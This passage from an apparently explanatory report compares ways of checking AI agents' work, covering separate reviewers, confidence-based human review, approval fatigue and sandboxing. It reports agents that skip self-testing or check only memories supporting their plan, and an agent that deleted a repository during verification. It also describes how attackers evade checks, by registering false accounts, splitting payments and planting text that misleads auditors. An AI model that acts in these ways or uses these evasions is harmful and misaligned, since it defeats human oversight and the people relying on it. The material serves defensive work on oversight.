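Agents rarely check their own work unprompted. In the coding runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, only 6% to 14% of turns with an edit were followed by a recognizable test before the next edit or the end of the run. Agents may also check the wrong things. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Nakayashiki in which agents could verify only a few of their memories and mostly chose ones that supported their existing plan. Letting the surrounding software decide what gets checked is therefore safer.

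Using a separate reviewer gave better value than asking the agent to check itself again. The reviewer was a cheaper model that started without the agent's conversation and ran its own tests, but it couldn't change the work.

| Who checks | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench | Total cost compared with no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, after the software refuses to let it finish | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 4.1 to 6.2 points | 1.48 to 1.76 times |
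| A separate reviewer | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

Further reviews added less. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy was 62.7% with one round of review, 65.6% with two and 66.1% with four. With so few tasks, differences of two or three points could be due to chance, but gains would shrink this way if later reviews missed many of the same faults.

Showing the reviewer the full trace as well as the agent's changes helped on Terminal-Bench, had mixed effects on SWE-bench and made the reviewer 29% to 43% more expensive. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend showing only the task and the changes. This makes sense for code, which a reviewer can test directly, but it would work poorly for detecting the false refund, because the amount and recipient match real records and only the trace shows why the agent decided to pay.

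Checks can also do damage. In one run, an agent given an extra instruction to verify its work deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. The run failed because this removed a script that the task required. The same model had passed without the instruction. A checker should have its own copy of the work or read-only access to it.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

A company can let an agent finish its work and then have a person review the doubtful results. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cheapest such policy that meets a required level of reliability. Its approach doesn't need a dollar value for the damage an error causes, which is useful when the error is a wrong medical finding.

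They had 16 agent systems answer 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system also stated its confidence. Answers above a chosen confidence level are accepted, and a clinician reviews the rest. Reliability is then:

share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewed answers

Chatrath and colleagues chose the confidence level for each system on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A policy qualified only if the lower end of its one-sided 95% interval was at least 76%.

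Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But to qualify, Claude Sonnet 5 needed 29.6% of its answers reviewed, while GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%. Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 5's accepted answers were about 83.8% accurate, so its overall reliability was 0.704 × 83.8% + 0.296 × 90% = 85.6%.

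That calculation assumes reviewers are right 90% of the time, because no clinician reviewed the answers. Claude Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify at 68%, but GPT-5.4's would need about 81%. A company should measure how often its own reviewers are right before relying on either policy.

The policy that needs the least review on past cases may also fail on new ones. GLM-5.2 needed review for 10.9% of its answers and reached an estimated 76.2%, but the lower end of its interval, 72.5%, was too low to qualify. To reduce such failures, Chatrath and colleagues required each policy to beat the target by five points on the first half of the cases. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of policies qualified with this margin and 46% without it.

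A target of 76% is low for medical work, and higher targets quickly eliminated most of the savings. At 85%, more than 90% of each system's answers needed review, partly because the method's five-point margin raises the target to 90%, the assumed accuracy of the reviewers.

These results apply to reviews at the end of a run. Such a review doesn't change what the agent did, so one set of recorded runs is enough to compare many policies. A check in the middle of a run changes what the agent does next, so each placement needs new runs or a simulation.

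### What human reviewers miss

Three small user studies, with 12 participants each, suggest that 90% may be optimistic for some kinds of review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked employees of a large technology company to supervise or review a web-browsing agent.

In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer. In another task, the agent's log showed three items in a shopping cart that held only two, and the participant believed the log.

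The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished run. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format was used with different questions, which could explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

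The third study compared an improved version of the list with the ordinary trace, with the questions balanced between them. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the improved list and 72.9% with the trace. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the difference came entirely from how often they rejected correct answers. Catching an error took them an average of 230 seconds with the list and 271 with the trace, though the sample is too small to rule out chance. When they missed an error, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the list and 3.6 with the trace.

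Catching 13 of 24 errors is a rate of 54%, with a Wilson interval of 35% to 72%. If the payment check caught harmful payments at that rate, its net saving would fall from $64,000 to $40,750. It would still save more than the summary check if it caught at least 46% of them. Comparing an account number with a supplier register should be easier than judging a web search, but the company would have to test this.

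Developers often settle for less than a full review. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. When tests serve as the check in this way, the miss rate depends on what they cover.

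### Too many requests for approval

Adding reviews can make each one less effective. Suppose the employee who catches 80% of harmful payments when reviewing 2,000 payments catches only 40% when reviewing all 10,000. The larger review costs $40,000 and prevents $36,000 of losses, so the company would be better off with no check.

People who get too many prompts may stop reading them or turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script doesn't show what the script contains.

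A long record of approvals is poor evidence that someone trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, notes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. The study suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Automatic approval doesn't always mean inattention. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

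The safest permission prompts to remove are those for actions that can't do lasting harm. An agent can act without asking inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The benefit depends on the sandbox being set up correctly.

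Removing the wrong approval prompts can let attacks through. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who become more likely to approve with each prompt. When the software prompted users only about amounts and new payees, 31% of attacks succeeded, and actions allowed without a prompt accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The fatigue rates were assumptions, so the exact figures matter less than where the successful attacks came from.

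An automatic auditor could reduce the number of reviews without leaving whole categories unchecked. At the rates Liu and colleagues measured, the employee would review about 156 payments instead of 2,000. But the auditor would miss 14% of the harmful payments, so the employee would have to catch about 84% of the harmful ones it flags, up from 80%, to match the original saving. The auditor's running cost would raise that figure. Adding the auditor is worthwhile only if a shorter list makes the employee more careful or if each review is expensive.

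### Attackers who know where the check is

The invoice calculation assumes that attackers don't react to the checks. The payment check covers both the PDF path and the memory path, but it works only if it recognizes account details as new. An attacker might first persuade someone to add the false account to the supplier register, so that later payments to it look routine. If half of the harmful payments avoided the check this way, the net saving would fall from $64,000 to $28,000.

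An attacker can also get around a check by splitting a large payment into small ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated this attack, which succeeded every time when the software checked only single payments. Adding a limit on the total paid over a period of time stopped every attempt.

The company could also review a random 5% of the 8,000 payments that don't set off the trigger, which would cost $1,600. If the employee catches 80% of the harmful payments in the sample, each harmful payment that doesn't set off the trigger has a 4% chance of being caught. With 20 such payments, the chance of catching at least one is about 56%, assuming each is caught or missed independently. Random checks therefore work better against repeated small thefts than against a single large one.

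An attacker can also target the checker. The attacks in *Blocking at the Boundary* were fixed before each run and not designed to fool the auditor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their auditor reads text an attacker may have written, and that misleading text presented as ordinary data can get past the auditor if nothing else in the trace contradicts it. Misleading text can't override a spending limit enforced by ordinary code, but an attacker who knows the limit can stay just below it.
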